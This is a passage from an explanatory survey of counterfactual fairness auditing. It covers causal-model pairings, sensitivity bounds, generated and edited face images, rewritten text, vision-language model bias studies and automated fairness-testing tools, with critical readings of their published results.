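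Fairadapt also lets the analyst choose *resolving variables*, features on which the analyst accepts group differences as legitimate. Fernandes Machado and colleagues give surgery during childbirth as an example. If Black mothers have less surgery only because their babies tend to be smaller, a test of hospital policy should account for birth weight.

In the artificial example from the section on flip tests, reversing one arrow lowered the counterpart's score from 61.40% to 56.34%. Fernandes Machado and colleagues break down the increase from the person's own score of 18.24% as follows, in percentage points.

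| Change | X₁ affects X₂ | X₂ affects X₁ |
|---|---|---|
| Group alone | −10.66 | −10.66 |
| First feature to move | +15.63 (X₁) | +14.51 (X₂) |
| Second feature to move | +38.18 (X₂) | +34.24 (X₁) |
| Total | +43.15 | +38.09 |

The first row is the all-else-equal comparison, and on its own it suggests that the model *favours* this person's group. Both adjusted comparisons reverse that conclusion. With a pass mark of 50%, the person fails and the counterpart passes under either graph, but with a pass mark of 60%, the result depends on the direction of the arrow. (The published scoring formula adds 1 for members of the other group, but the reported figures fit only if it subtracts 1.)

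Methods can give similar average gaps and still disagree about individuals. In the job example, both pairings give an average gap of exactly 10 points but disagree completely about the women who scored 50 and 70. The close averages that Fairadapt, ordinary optimal transport and sequential transport gave on the law school data could hide similar disagreements. The three methods also agreed closely for a classifier without race as an input, with average gaps between Black students and their White counterparts of 0.1918, 0.1821 and 0.1817. It would be more useful to average the size of the difference between two methods' results for each student, so that differences in opposite directions couldn't cancel out.

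### Is counterfactual fairness just demographic parity?

If the data can't determine the pairs, a requirement that depends on them might reduce to one that doesn't. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argue with two theorems that counterfactual fairness reduces in this way. According to the first, every counterfactually fair model satisfies demographic parity, provided the background factors are independent of the protected attribute. According to the second, a trivial modification makes any model with demographic parity counterfactually fair. Their proof of the second theorem uses the model's own prediction as the background factor. Under parity, this "factor" has the same distribution in every group, and a model that outputs it gives the same answer whatever the person's sex or race.

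Silva (2024), a co-author of the original paper on counterfactual fairness, rejects the second theorem in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*. Silva argues that calling a prediction a background factor doesn't make it a cause of anything. In Silva's counterexample, a model scores people by how many standard deviations they are above or below their own group's average. The scores have the same distribution in both groups, so the model satisfies demographic parity. Whether it is counterfactually fair depends on ρ, the correlation between the features a person would have had in one group and in the other. Nobody observes both for the same person, so no data can reveal ρ.

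If ρ is 1, someone who scores two standard deviations above the average has a counterpart who does too, and the model is counterfactually fair. If ρ is 0.5, the counterpart's expected score is one standard deviation above the average, and if ρ is −1, it is two below. Similarly, in the job example, an employer who hired only the top scorer from each group would satisfy parity, but the top woman's counterpart is the top man under the first equation and the bottom man under the second.

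Silva is right about what the requirement means. Rosenblatt and Witter say they assume that whoever builds the model may also choose the causal story. Their construction is valid under that assumption, but it only shows how easily a company could pass its own test. The section on flip tests described a similar trick, in which a company sorts each group by score and pairs people in order. De Lara and colleagues call such practices fair-washing and want practitioners to justify their choice of counterparts.

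The first theorem is more useful, within limits. In an appendix, Kusner and colleagues gave conditions under which a model built on background factors satisfies parity. Silva accepts that this holds for models that use only background factors unrelated to the protected attribute, but not in general. Suppose the protected attribute is religion and a model uses the country where a person's parents were born. Changing the person's religion wouldn't change their parents' birthplace, so the model can be counterfactually fair even if its results differ sharply between religions.

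Without confounding, a simple comparison of rates can refute counterfactual fairness, as *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves for a model of the Berkeley case. In that model, a real gap between men's and women's overall admission rates would rule out counterfactual fairness even if every department treated the sexes alike, because the requirement also covers the effect of sex on where people apply. Equal overall rates would not prove that the requirement was met.

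Rosenblatt and Witter ran another useful check in their law school experiments. They divided students into four groups by race and sex and inferred background factors from additive equations of the same form as those that raised one non-white student's LSAT score from 43 to 47.64. The equations assume that these factors don't depend on group, but the inferred LSAT factor did (p ≈ 3 × 10⁻¹⁸), so the model was wrong in at least that respect. Any auditor can run this check before relying on a causal model's counterparts, although passing it wouldn't prove the pairs correct.

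They also ranked 40 randomly chosen Black men by their predicted grades. The order changed radically between the methods of Kusner and colleagues, but stayed the same under two simple adjustments that enforce parity. Rosenblatt and Witter ask how two algorithms can be fair under the same definition but disagree so much about individuals. The answer, following Silva's argument, is that the algorithms are fair under different causal models.

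### Parity among people of equal ability

*Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* finds a narrower connection between the two requirements. It assumes that a tester can recover a person's underlying ability from their record, and that the rest of the record also depends on luck. Under these assumptions, counterfactual fairness is equivalent to demographic parity at each level of ability. A woman's counterpart is then a random man with the same ability, whose luck may differ from hers.

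The paper's artificial data show why overall parity isn't enough. Higher ability raises the recorded feature in one group and lowers it in the other, as in the reversed equation. A method that enforced only overall parity removed the gap between the groups but left 25% of the original counterfactual unfairness. The paper's own method removed both, but its error was 101 times that of the uncorrected model, compared with 85 times for the parity-only method.

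On the law school data, whether the overall-parity method appeared to reduce counterfactual unfairness depended on how the researchers estimated ability. Measured unfairness fell to 9% of the uncorrected model's level when they used a causal model like that of Kusner and colleagues, but rose to 16.6 times that level when they used a variational autoencoder. The paper's own method reduced it in both cases, to 1% and 20% respectively, but these figures also depend on ability being estimated correctly.

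### When nobody is sure of the graph

Ten variables can form about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ causal graphs without loops, so experts are unlikely to agree on every arrow. *CAFE* (2026) proves that if the background factors are additive and the data meet some further conditions, each graph gives exactly one counterfactual result for each person. This leaves only the graph uncertain, but without the additive assumption, a person's counterpart could be uncertain even if experts agreed on the graph.

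Valério, Zerva and colleagues (2025) audit a model under many causal graphs in *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty*. The auditor first states any firm beliefs about causes, such as that nothing else in the records causes race. An algorithm then searches repeated random resamples of the data for graphs that fit. The auditor fits linear equations to each graph and uses them to generate a counterpart for every person. The audit reports how many of the model's results differ between people and their counterparts, with an interval that covers the variation between graphs.

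On artificial data with two features, an audit of one classifier gave these results for people who had originally received a negative prediction.

| Stated beliefs | Share switching to positive | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.0% | 0% to 67.8% |
| The attribute comes before both features | 59.5% | 50.3% to 71.2% |
| The attribute has no direct effect on the first feature | 0.3% | 0% to 4.8% |

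The last two rows show opposite results from the same data, and the last row has the narrowest interval. A narrow interval can therefore result from a strong assumption as well as from strong evidence.

Valério and colleagues also trained classifiers to predict reoffending from COMPAS records, court data from Broward County, Florida, without race as an input. They required the search to place race, age and sex before all other variables, with no effects among the three. With one classifier, 28.8% of the White defendants predicted not to reoffend were predicted to reoffend when replaced with their Black counterparts, and both ends of the interval were also 28.8%. With two other classifiers, the shares were 42.2% and 26.5%. The researchers describe this as pinpointing bias with high confidence, but every graph assumed linear equations and no hidden common causes, and the intervals don't account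 for doubt about either assumption.

### What bounds can offer an auditor

An auditor can calculate bounds that hold under every pairing instead of choosing one. Suppose an employer hires 30% of women and 50% of men, and the women's counterparts as a group have the same distribution as the real men. Half of the women then have a hired counterpart, so at most 50% of women are rejected while their counterpart is hired. The share is at least 20%, because at most 30% of women can be hired along with their counterpart. Rejected women make up 70% of all women, so between 29% and 71% of them have a hired counterpart.

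These bounds support a finding about the group, but they are too wide to decide most individual complaints. A *sensitivity analysis* can narrow the range for one person by varying the assumption that matters most and recording when the answer changes. In Silva's model, that assumption is ρ. Suppose women's test scores average 60 and men's 70, both with a standard deviation of 10. The pass mark is 75, and a woman who scores 70 fails. The probability that her male counterpart would pass is as follows.

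| Correlation ρ | Probability that the counterpart passes |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100% |
| 0.9 | 82% |
| 0.7 | 61% |
| 0.5 | 50% |
| 0 | 31% |
| −1 | 0% |

Without any restriction on ρ, her case could be decided either way. If both sides accept that ρ is above 0.5, her counterpart would more likely than not have passed, so they don't need to agree on an exact value.

Other assumptions can vary too. Valério and colleagues describe two approaches. Kilbertus and colleagues keep the graph fixed and calculate how unfair a model could be if hidden factors linked the graph's variables. When only part of the graph is known, Zuo and colleagues identify features that the protected attribute can't affect and build predictions from those alone. Zuo's method helps a company designing a new model more than someone challenging an old one. Silva wants more research on ranges of possible counterfactuals, which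 would let an auditor report the assumptions under which a complaint succeeds or fails.

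## Experiments with generated faces and rewritten text

An auditor can test whether a system would have given a different result if the same photograph had shown a man's face, or if the same CV had carried a man's name. The auditor alters the photograph or document, runs the system on both versions and compares the results. This avoids having to guess how a person's whole life would have differed if she had been a man.

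The altered version is a generated comparator, usually an all-else-equal one. Like Mike in the tenure example, it can expose a system that reacts to sex directly, but not one that penalises a career break. Keeping all else equal is also harder in a photograph than in a table of features, where the auditor can change only the entry for sex. Software that makes a face look female may also lengthen the hair or add a smile. If the result then changes, the auditor can't tell which difference caused it.

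### How a direction comes to stand for an attribute

Denton, Hutchinson and colleagues (2019), in *Image Counterfactual Sensitivity Analysis for Detecting Unintended Bias*, altered faces with a generative adversarial network, the kind of model that FlipTest also uses. Its generator G turned a list of 128 numbers, the *latent code* z, into a picture of a face. No single number controlled makeup or age. But the codes of faces with heavy makeup tended to lie in a different region from the codes of faces without it, and the researchers found the direction from one region to the other in four steps:

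1. Take celebrity photographs that carry labels for heavy makeup, and use another network to estimate each one's latent code. The researchers used 800 codes with makeup and 800 without.
2. Fit a linear classifier, w·z + b, that is positive for codes with makeup and negative for the rest.
3. Take the direction at right angles to the boundary between them, d = w/‖w‖.
4. Move a face's code along that direction and generate the picture again, as G(z + λd). A positive λ adds makeup and a negative λ removes it.

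The system under test decided whether a face was smiling. On real photographs it missed 11.2% of the men's smiles and 5.0% of the women's, but the men and women in those photographs differed in many ways. The generated faces allowed a more controlled comparison,

S = average of [f(G(z + d)) − f(G(z))],

where f is the system's smile score. Denton and colleagues also counted how often the answer flipped in each direction.

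Changing a face's apparent age, makeup, hair colour or stubble affected the smile predictions, even when the mouth looked the same. The researchers judged the mouths by eye and left a test with human raters to later work, so slight changes in expression could explain the result.

The researchers chose not to alter apparent sex because the labels allowed only two values, and they expected a direction learned from those labels to capture a bundle of stereotyped features. Similarly, their makeup direction sometimes changed the hair or added or removed a beard. *Distributionally Generative Augmentation for Fair Facial Attribute Classification* (2024) explains that if two attributes occur together in the training photographs, the classifier's boundary tilts to reflect both, so moving a code across it changes both.

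### Correcting a tilted direction

Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, removed some of this tilt by *orthogonalisation*. Suppose a latent code has only two numbers, z₁ and z₂, and the score for looking female is z₁ while the score for long hair is 0.6z₁ + 0.8z₂. One step in the hair direction, (0.6, 0.8), raises the hair score by 1 but also raises the female score by 0.6. Subtracting the part of the hair direction that overlaps with the sex direction leaves (0, 0.8). Moving in this direction lengthens the hair without changing the female score.

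Without the correction, shortening the hair also made faces look more masculine. The correction removed this effect in the paper's examples, but it can only work for attributes that somebody has measured, because the software needs a direction for each one.

To find the directions, Balakrishnan and colleagues asked people to rate 5,000 generated faces. They did not use an existing classifier because its biases would have affected the directions. They then generated 1,000 sets of eight faces, covering every combination of light or dark skin, short or medium-length hair, and male or female appearance. Five people rated each face on each of eight scales, including how fake it looked. The 520,000 ratings took about ten hours to collect and, at 1.2 cents each, cost about $6,200.

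The researchers also treated the ratings as the correct labels. If the generator was supposed to produce a woman but the raters saw a man, the face counted as a man's. The researchers dropped faces that looked fake or ambiguous, then removed children and teenagers, which left 5,335 of the 8,000.

### Where real photographs gave a different answer

Balakrishnan and colleagues used these faces to test two classifiers that predict a person's sex. They also tested them on photographs of African and Scandinavian members of parliament. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru had used such photographs to show that commercial systems made far more errors on dark-skinned women than on anyone else.

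The two classifiers had the same weakness on the real photographs. On the generated faces, skin colour had a negligible effect once the researchers adjusted for the other attributes, while hair length, facial hair, makeup, age and sex all mattered. The researchers attributed the different results to hair length. Almost none of the light-skinned women in parliament had short hair, so a classifier that made more errors on short-haired women would appear to do worse on dark-skinned women. Developers might address a skin-colour problem by training on more dark-skinned women, but a hair-length problem by training on more short-haired women and long-haired men of every race.

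The hair explanation is plausible, but flaws in the generated faces make it less certain. When the generator turned a dark-skinned man into a dark-skinned woman, it tended to add earrings. A classifier could use earrings to recognise women, which would hide a weakness on dark-skinned women's faces. Nobody had rated the faces for earrings, so the analysis could not adjust for them. The generator also often gave men beards when it lengthened their hair, which may be why long hair caused few errors on men. Both classifiers were the researchers' own, so the result doesn't overturn the findings about commercial systems.

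### Faces that belong to nobody

Face recognition systems decide whether two photographs show the same person, which poses an extra problem for generated pictures because they show no real person. Liang, Perona and Balakrishnan (2023), in *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition*, relied on human judgements instead. Nine raters judged each pair of faces, and the researchers dropped the two highest and two lowest judgements and averaged the other five.

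The researchers began with 1,000 random faces and kept 100 that were realistic and varied. They made six versions of each face, one male and one female for each of three racial groups (White, Black and East Asian), and then changed each version's pose, lighting, expression and age. This gave 10,200 faces, which they combined into 48,000 pairs. Raters made 555,000 judgements, including 432,000 about whether a pair showed the same person.

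The three publicly available systems in the study all made the fewest errors on White faces. When age changed, all three did worst on Black men, but when pose changed, one of them did much worse on Black women than on any other group.

These error rates depend on the raters judging every group equally well. People generally recognise faces from their own group better than others, and Liang and colleagues could not ensure that raters came from different parts of the world, but the raters' judgements showed no significant differences between groups. The researchers also repeated the test without hair, in case pairs from the same starting face shared a hairstyle, and found similar trends.

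In *Social perception of faces in a vision-language model*, Hausladen, Knott and colleagues (2024) used 18,000 faces from the same source to test CLIP, a widely used model that measures how well a picture fits a caption. They compared each face's fit to captions such as "a photo of a friendly person" with its fit to the same caption without the adjective. Changing the smile affected these scores more than changing age did, and changing the lighting affected them about as much as changing age. An editing tool that makes someone look older and slightly less cheerful could therefore produce an apparent age bias that is actually caused by the change in smile.

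The oddest results were for Black women, whose faces got the lowest competence scores of any group when they smiled least and the highest when they smiled most. Their scores also varied with age in unusual ways that did not appear in two collections of real photographs, which together had about 53,000 usable faces. Hausladen and colleagues conclude that uncontrolled differences in expression, pose and lighting hid these patterns in the real photographs. But the same mismatch would appear if the generator drew Black women's faces in some peculiar way. The researchers found that the generated and real faces were similar on six overall measures, though those measures do not test the age patterns.

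### Editing photographs with diffusion models

Newer audits mostly start from a photograph of a real person. A *diffusion model* learns to remove noise from pictures, and it can produce a new picture by starting from pure noise and removing it step by step. An editing version also takes the original photograph and a written instruction, such as "make this person look male", and uses both to guide each step. The auditor doesn't have to find a direction in a latent space, but has less control over what else changes.

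In *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?*, Jung, Yu and colleagues (2026) used a diffusion editor to change the apparent sex of people in two public collections of face photographs, and measured how often the edits succeeded. Five people checked every pair, and five others then checked the pairs that at least three of the first group had approved.

| | CelebA | LFW |
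|---|---|---|
| Pairs generated | 720 | 632 |
| Pairs kept | 230 (32%) | 144 (23%) |
| Kept pairs in which apparent sex changed correctly | 96.5% | 98.6% |
| Kept pairs in which smile and hair colour stayed the same | 96.0% | 93.8% |

Human checking worked well here only because the researchers discarded most of the pairs. *CounterFace* (2024) uses automated checks for a similar purpose.

The editor had a known tendency to remove makeup when it made a woman look male, and Jung and colleagues wrote their guidelines so that raters would not reject a pair for this alone. This complicates the LFW results, because the classifiers under test had to recognise smiles, and makeup affected the smile classifier that Denton and colleagues tested. An ordinary classifier gave different answers for the two images in 18.1% of the LFW pairs, and some of those differences may be due to makeup.

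Passing the pair test did not make a classifier fair to the groups as a whole. Jung and colleagues trained classifiers to give both pictures in a pair the same answer, which cut disagreements from 10.3% to 2.5% on CelebA, where the task was to recognise blond hair. But among people with the same true hair colour, the largest gap between men and women in the classifier's answers rose from 47 to 51 percentage points.

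The researchers trace this to features such as hair length, which the edits are meant to leave unchanged. A classifier that relies on hair length gives the same output for a long-haired woman and her edited male counterpart, who also has long hair, but it can still treat most women differently from most men. An auditor could also change the hair length, which would produce something closer to an adjusted comparator, but would then have to decide how long the male counterpart's hair should be.

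*Pinpoint Counterfactuals* (2024) warns that image generators add their own stereotypes to a picture through clothing, pose and setting. If a request for a male version of a nurse also produces a doctor's coat, the tested system's answer may change because of the coat rather than the gender. The paper proposes restricting edits to a small part of the original picture and using plain instructions that are unlikely to trigger stereotypes.

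### What vision-language models do with an edited face

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) followed this approach in *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos*. They collected eight photographs for each of six occupations and used Google's Gemini 3 Pro image editor to make ten versions of each photograph, covering five racial groups and both sexes. They instructed the editor to change the face and keep the clothes, pose, expression and background. They then showed the 480 edited pictures to five models released in 2024 and 2025 that accept both images and text.

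In one task, the models were given a male and a female version of the same photograph. They usually picked the man as the higher earner and the woman as the person they would rather ask for directions. When the researchers repeated the income question several times with random sampling, the models chose the man in 98.6% of comparisons. However, the researchers had instructed the models to imitate how people in society might judge by appearance, even if those judgements were stereotypes, so the results can't distinguish a model that can reproduce a stereotype from one that acts on it.

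In another task, the models had to guess a person's salary band and education from one picture. Men and women earn different amounts on average, so even accurate guesses would differ by sex.

In the last task, which came closest to a real decision, each model acted as a hiring manager and recommended a salary after seeing a job title, a short biography with no name or sex, and a portrait. Combining 50 biographies per occupation with every portrait gave 24,000 cases. The table shows how often the results for the three models with published tests were statistically significant.

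| Model | Occupations with a race effect | Occupations with a sex effect | Race, all occupations together | Sex, all occupations together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 90B | 6 of 6 | 1 of 6 | p < 0.001 | p = 0.133 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 of 6 | 2 of 6 | p = 0.470 | p = 0.082 |
| GPT-5 | 1 of 6 | 0 of 6 | p = 0.055 | p = 0.349 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that disparities persist under strict control. The evidence is strong for racial disparities in Llama, mixed for Gemini and weak for GPT-5. GPT-5 had one significant result in 18 tests, including those for combined effects of race and sex, which is about what chance alone would produce. The researchers rightly add that opposite effects can cancel out when occupations are combined, which may have happened with Gemini.

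### Checking that the edit did not cause the difference

Chen and colleagues also ran an unusually full set of checks, and these give some idea of how well the usual remedies work.

The edits were mostly confined to the face, where pixels changed about six times as much as elsewhere. A separate model, GPT-4o, identified the intended race and sex in 97.9% of the pictures it checked. Expression was less stable, differing from the usual expression for that photograph in 12.1% of pictures despite the instruction to preserve it. Leaving those pictures out barely changed how the models ranked the groups by how safe they seemed to approach (rank correlation 0.94).

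A *placebo edit* changes a picture in a way that should not matter, to measure how much the answers change anyway. Chen and colleagues used mirror images. The models gave the same answer for both versions 91% of the time for education but only 82% of the time for salary. The gaps between groups did not change significantly, which supports conclusions about averages. But a complainant who relied on one pair of pictures would have a weak case, because the model might have changed its answer for a mirror image too.

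The check with the most troubling result used a second editor, from OpenAI, on 12 of the photographs. Chen and colleagues compared the direction of the race and sex gaps under the two editors for three models and two questions, 12 comparisons in all. In five of them, the editors agreed on the direction in only half of the occupations, which is no better than chance. The researchers say that the broad pattern survived. Their evidence is mainly a measure of how far each group's answers differ from everyone's, which changed little between editors. This measure cannot be negative, and in a small sample it will nearly always be above zero even if the model treats everyone alike.

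The choice of photographs mattered too. When the researchers recalculated the salary and education gaps many times with different random selections of their photographs, the gap between men and women was reliably different from zero in only one of eight combinations of model and question, and the gaps by race were in four. Collecting more answers from the same model can't make up for having only eight photographs per occupation.

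Editing only the face can also put a woman's face on a man's body in a man's suit. The sex gap in salary guesses was about a third larger among pictures where the new face didn't match the sex of the person in the original photograph. The gap persisted when the sexes matched, so the mismatch probably exaggerated it rather than causing it.

### Swapping a word or rewriting the document

Text looks easier to edit, because an auditor can replace "Emily" with "James" and change nothing else. Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment relied on names in the same way. Anyone can inspect such a change, and it can't accidentally alter the applicant's apparent skill. But the edited document can contradict itself, for example if James's CV lists the captaincy of a women's hockey team. Names also suggest age and social class, in addition to sex and race.

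Swapping words can change what a sentence means. *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (Garg, Perot and colleagues, 2019) studied this problem in software that detects abusive comments, and Denton and colleagues describe their own experiment as its counterpart for images. "Some people are gay" and "Some people are straight" are both harmless, so the software should score them alike. But "That's so gay" is a familiar insult and "That's so straight" is not, so a good detector should score them differently. Garg and colleagues call such pairs *asymmetric counterfactuals*. They are more common among abusive comments, which often depend on a stereotype about one group, so the researchers reported results for abusive and harmless comments separately.

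Swapping gender in a CV can have the same effect. Changing "the first woman to lead the department" to "the first man to lead the department" may turn an achievement into an ordinary appointment or an even more surprising one, depending on the department.

A language model can avoid some of these problems by rewriting the whole text. In *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing*, Fryer, Axelrod and colleagues (2022) used large language models to rewrite online comments so that they referred to a different group. Substituting words from a list misses indirect references, such as a mention of a mosque, and often breaks the grammar. A language model can change the mosque to a church and adjust the rest of the sentence. Fryer and colleagues found that this produced more complex pairs of comments than word lists could, and they used the pairs to test a detector of abusive comments.

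With generated rewrites, the auditor no longer knows exactly what changed. A model that rewrites Emily's CV as James's might turn "helped run a project" into "ran a project", and a screening system that then prefers James would be responding to his apparent experience. As a placebo test, the auditor can ask the same model to rewrite Emily's CV for another woman and record how much the score changes. Only a larger change for James counts as evidence of discrimination. Human raters who see both versions without names can also judge which applicant seems more skilled.

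Removing clues about identity is also imperfect. For two of their occupations, chief executive and cook, Chen and colleagues had a language model write the biographies and then removed names, pronouns and other identifiers. A check using another model found that 5% still revealed something about the person's identity.

### CV screening and the choice of prompt

*Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) gives a practical reason to automate this work. A proper test needs dozens of matched CVs for each type of job, and an employer should repeat it whenever the supplier retrains the screening model. Writing the CVs by hand is too slow and expensive, so the paper combines generating matched CVs and measuring differences in one process.

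*PopResume* (2026) compared models' scores for pictures of CVs with and without a generated profile photograph. It estimated the *direct effect* of each protected attribute, the part of its effect on the score that doesn't run through the applicant's qualifications. Adding photographs noticeably increased the direct effect in 8 of 20 comparisons. This may be because a photograph makes race and sex easier to detect, as the researchers suggest. But they generated each photograph from the applicant's demographic details, so the photographs may also have differed in other things the generator associates with those details, such as clothes or expression.

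The instruction that accompanies a document can matter more than the edit. Vladimirova, Franceschi and Issenhuth (2026), in *Position*, had a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, write about Christian and Muslim men and women in four occupations. They used four kinds of task, each with five wordings, two settings for randomness and five random seeds, or 3,200 outputs if they ran every combination. Stereotyped words appeared in more than 5% of outputs for every group when the model continued a story, but for no group when it wrote a memo for a personnel department. An auditor could honestly report either result, so an audit of a hiring system should use the instructions that the employer uses.

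Vladimirova and colleagues recommend giving both versions of a prompt the same settings and the same *random seed*, the number that determines a model's random choices. Otherwise, a difference between the results for Emily and James might also have appeared between two runs for Emily. A fixed seed makes the test repeatable, but auditors still need to try several seeds because the result from any one may not be typical. Auditors also need to count refusals, because if a model declines to assess one group more often, leaving those cases out hides a difference in treatment.

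### Auditing a hiring model one decision at a time

Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, proposed a method that produces a result for each applicant. Despite the title, it involves no CVs. The audited system is a simple statistical model trained on the Adult data, where a "successful applicant" is someone with an income above $50,000. For each person, the audit changes sex, race and age group to the values of the advantaged group, leaves education, working hours and type of employer alone, and runs the model again. The shift is

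Δ(x) = s(x) − s(x′),

where s is the model's score, x the original record and x′ the altered one. The audit flags a decision if the two scores fall on opposite sides of the pass mark.

The audit flagged 8.0% of 14,653 decisions, but only about 130, or 0.9% of all decisions, were rejections of people who would have succeeded. With decisions ranked by the size of the shift, a reviewer who read the first 5% would find 55% of these people, compared with 6% for a reviewer who picked cases by group membership. To find 80% of them, the reviewer would have to read 34% of all cases.

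Barach also reports that the size of the shift identified the flagged decisions with an area under the ROC curve of 0.963, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This is weak evidence that the method detects discrimination. A decision counts as biased if it changes when the protected attributes change, and the size of the shift is how far it moves in that same test, so the two were bound to agree closely.

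The explanations that accompany each result are also incomplete. One rejected woman scored 28.1, and her altered record scored 66.3, a gap of about 38 points. The audit attributes 9.8 points to sex, 7.2 to age and 4.5 to race, which leaves more than 16 points unexplained. The itemised figures come from a simplified copy of the model.

In the other flagged decisions, about 1,040, people succeeded but their altered records failed. That should not happen if the alteration gives everyone the advantaged group's values. The likely cause is age. Barach treats people over 40 as disadvantaged, but in these data they are more likely than younger people to have high incomes, so the alteration probably removed an advantage.

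In the paper's correction experiment, Barach replaced every flagged decision with the result for the altered record, and women's success rate rose from 8% of men's to 45%. The published figures imply that women's rate rose from about 1.4% to 3.6%, while men's fell from about 18% to 8%. Most of the improvement therefore came from rejecting men who had previously succeeded. Barach advises sending flagged decisions to a human reviewer instead of correcting them automatically. He attributes the remaining gap to education and working hours, which differ between the sexes but which the audit leaves unchanged.

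## Invented test cases and the problem of implausible people

Barach's audit altered the records of real people, but software engineers often invent both people in the pair. A program makes up a record, copies it with only the protected attribute changed, and runs the model on both versions. This is called *attribute flipping*, and the pair is a *discriminatory pair* if the results differ. The comparator is always all-else-equal, and the test requires no past decisions, causal model or complainant.

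The main practical difficulty is the number of possible records. *Causally Perturbed Fairness Testing* (2025) reports between 9.2 million and about 4 × 10¹⁵ for the datasets in its experiments. Much of the research has therefore gone into faster searching.

### Searching for pairs

Galhotra, Brun and Meliou (2017), in *Fairness Testing*, built a tool called Themis that searches at random. It draws a random record, tries the other values of the chosen attributes and notes whether any of them changes the result. The *causal discrimination score*, p, is the share of records for which one does. After r records the margin of error is

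z√(p(1 − p)/r),

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. Themis stops when the margin is small enough.

The researchers tested 20 versions of eight systems, trained on the Adult and German credit data. One was a decision tree designed to avoid sex discrimination. Its rates for men and women differed by only 0.5 percentage points, but changing sex altered its answer for 11.3% of records. As in FlipTest, flips in opposite directions cancelled out in the group rates.

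Another system scored 98.1% for country and race together. A record counts toward this score if *any* combination of country and race changes its result, and the Adult data list dozens of countries, so the high score is less alarming than it looks. Small scores are also unreliable. Galhotra and colleagues prove that the gap between group rates can't exceed the causal score, yet in seven of their published estimates it does, by up to 1.7 points.

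Udeshi, Arora and Chattopadhyay (2018), in *Automated Directed Fairness Testing*, made the search more selective. Small changes to a record rarely change a model's output much, so discriminatory pairs should have others nearby. Their tool, Aequitas, first samples records at random. If 1% of records are discriminatory, 300 draws will find at least one 95% of the time. Aequitas then moves a non-protected feature of that record up or down by one step and tests again. Its more advanced versions favour the changes that have worked before. Up to 70% of the records it generated were discriminatory. Because the search concentrates on areas where it has already found discrimination, that figure doesn't measure how often the model discriminates.

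*Automatic Fairness Testing of Neural Classifiers through Adversarial Sampling* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes ADF, a tool that uses a neural network's *gradients*, which give the change in its output for a small change in each input. ADF starts from a real record and changes features other than sex to widen the gap between the outputs for the two sexes. In the paper's toy example, adding one unit to the first feature raises the output by 0.45, more than the other unprotected feature does, so ADF adds a unit to the first feature and tests again. After finding a pair of records that differ only in sex but are classified differently, it makes small changes that should not affect the outputs, to find similar pairs. On tabular data, ADF generated about 25 times as many discriminatory records as earlier methods.

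Engineers want large numbers of pairs partly to retrain models on them, but the counts are a poor measure of discrimination. *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles* (2025) reports 999,987 discriminatory inputs for one credit model in 31.7 seconds, while the best competing method found at most 1,930 in an hour. The count was close to a million because the researchers had asked for a million, and the same model scored a nearly perfect 0.9996 on the paper's fairness measure.

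### One record, nineteen scores

*Uncovering Discrimination Clusters* (Akash, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) measures how severe the discrimination is instead of counting pairs. It holds a person's other features fixed, tries every combination of protected attributes, and sorts the model's scores into bands 5 percentage points wide. A record is *k-discriminant* if its scores fall into k different bands. For one network trained on the Adult data, the worst records reached 19 of the 20 possible bands. The model's predicted chance of a high income could therefore range from very low to very high for people with the same education, job and hours. Only about 4 of the 2,245 discriminatory records were this extreme.

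Their tool, HyFair, first gives two copies of the network the same unprotected features and uses an optimisation solver to find the largest possible gap between their outputs. If that gap is at most 5 points, the network passes for every possible input, which random search cannot prove. Otherwise, HyFair uses *simulated annealing* to look for records with more bands. This is a random search that sometimes accepts a worse candidate to avoid getting stuck. HyFair found more discriminatory records than Fairify, an earlier solver-based tool, on 17 of 20 networks.

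The guarantee needs checking, though. Akash and colleagues say they certified two networks trained on bank marketing data as fair, but this contradicts their own results, in which Fairify found discriminatory records in both. In one of the networks, the scores for those records spread over about five bands.

### Proxies that a flip misses

If a model doesn't receive the protected attribute, the two records in each pair give the model the same input. The test therefore finds no discrimination, however heavily the model relies on postcodes or job histories.

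Researchers sometimes overlook this limit. Udeshi and colleagues explain that hiding ethnicity from a lender's model may not work, because the model can infer it from where people live. They give this as a reason for testing, but their tool, Aequitas, can't find the problem because it changes only the protected attribute. Galhotra and colleagues cite software that Amazon used in 2016 to choose areas for free same-day delivery, which excluded minority neighbourhoods without using race. They say their tool, Themis, could have detected this, but only its other test could have done so, by comparing group rates on a realistic sample of customers.

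A flip can miss discrimination through proxies even when the model receives the attribute. *Prediction Sensitivity* (2022) notes that a model trained on flipped copies of the Adult records may still discriminate through job category, because the flip leaves everyone's job unchanged.

Akash, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Invariants*, adjust the dependent features as well. One of their examples is a hiring program that uses only an applicant's years of experience and college rank, where a lower number is better. It hires anyone whose college ranks 5 or better, or whose experience minus college rank exceeds −5. In the invented population, belonging to one ethnic group adds 5 to an applicant's college rank.

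An applicant outside that group with 13 years' experience and a college ranked 16 has a difference of −3, so the program hires them. As a member of the group, the same applicant would have a college ranked 21 and a difference of −8, and would be rejected. Changing only ethnicity reveals no discrimination here, while the adjusted comparison found 2,250 discriminatory pairs among 30,000.

The researchers' tool, Remi, then trains a decision tree to predict which pairs are discriminatory and turns its branches into rules. One rule picks out applicants with 12 to 15 years' experience and a college ranked between about 15 and 17. When a new applicant matches a rule, the system can refer the case to a person instead of deciding automatically, or change the result. The rules cut the number of discriminatory pairs from 2,250 to 2, and similar rules reduced discriminatory decisions in neural networks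 by 40% to 70%. The hiring result depends on knowing exactly how ethnicity affects college rank, which the researchers knew only because the effect was written into the program that generated the applicants.

### Female husbands

The Adult dataset records married people as husbands or wives. Changing only a man's recorded sex can therefore create a female husband, a combination essentially absent from the data.

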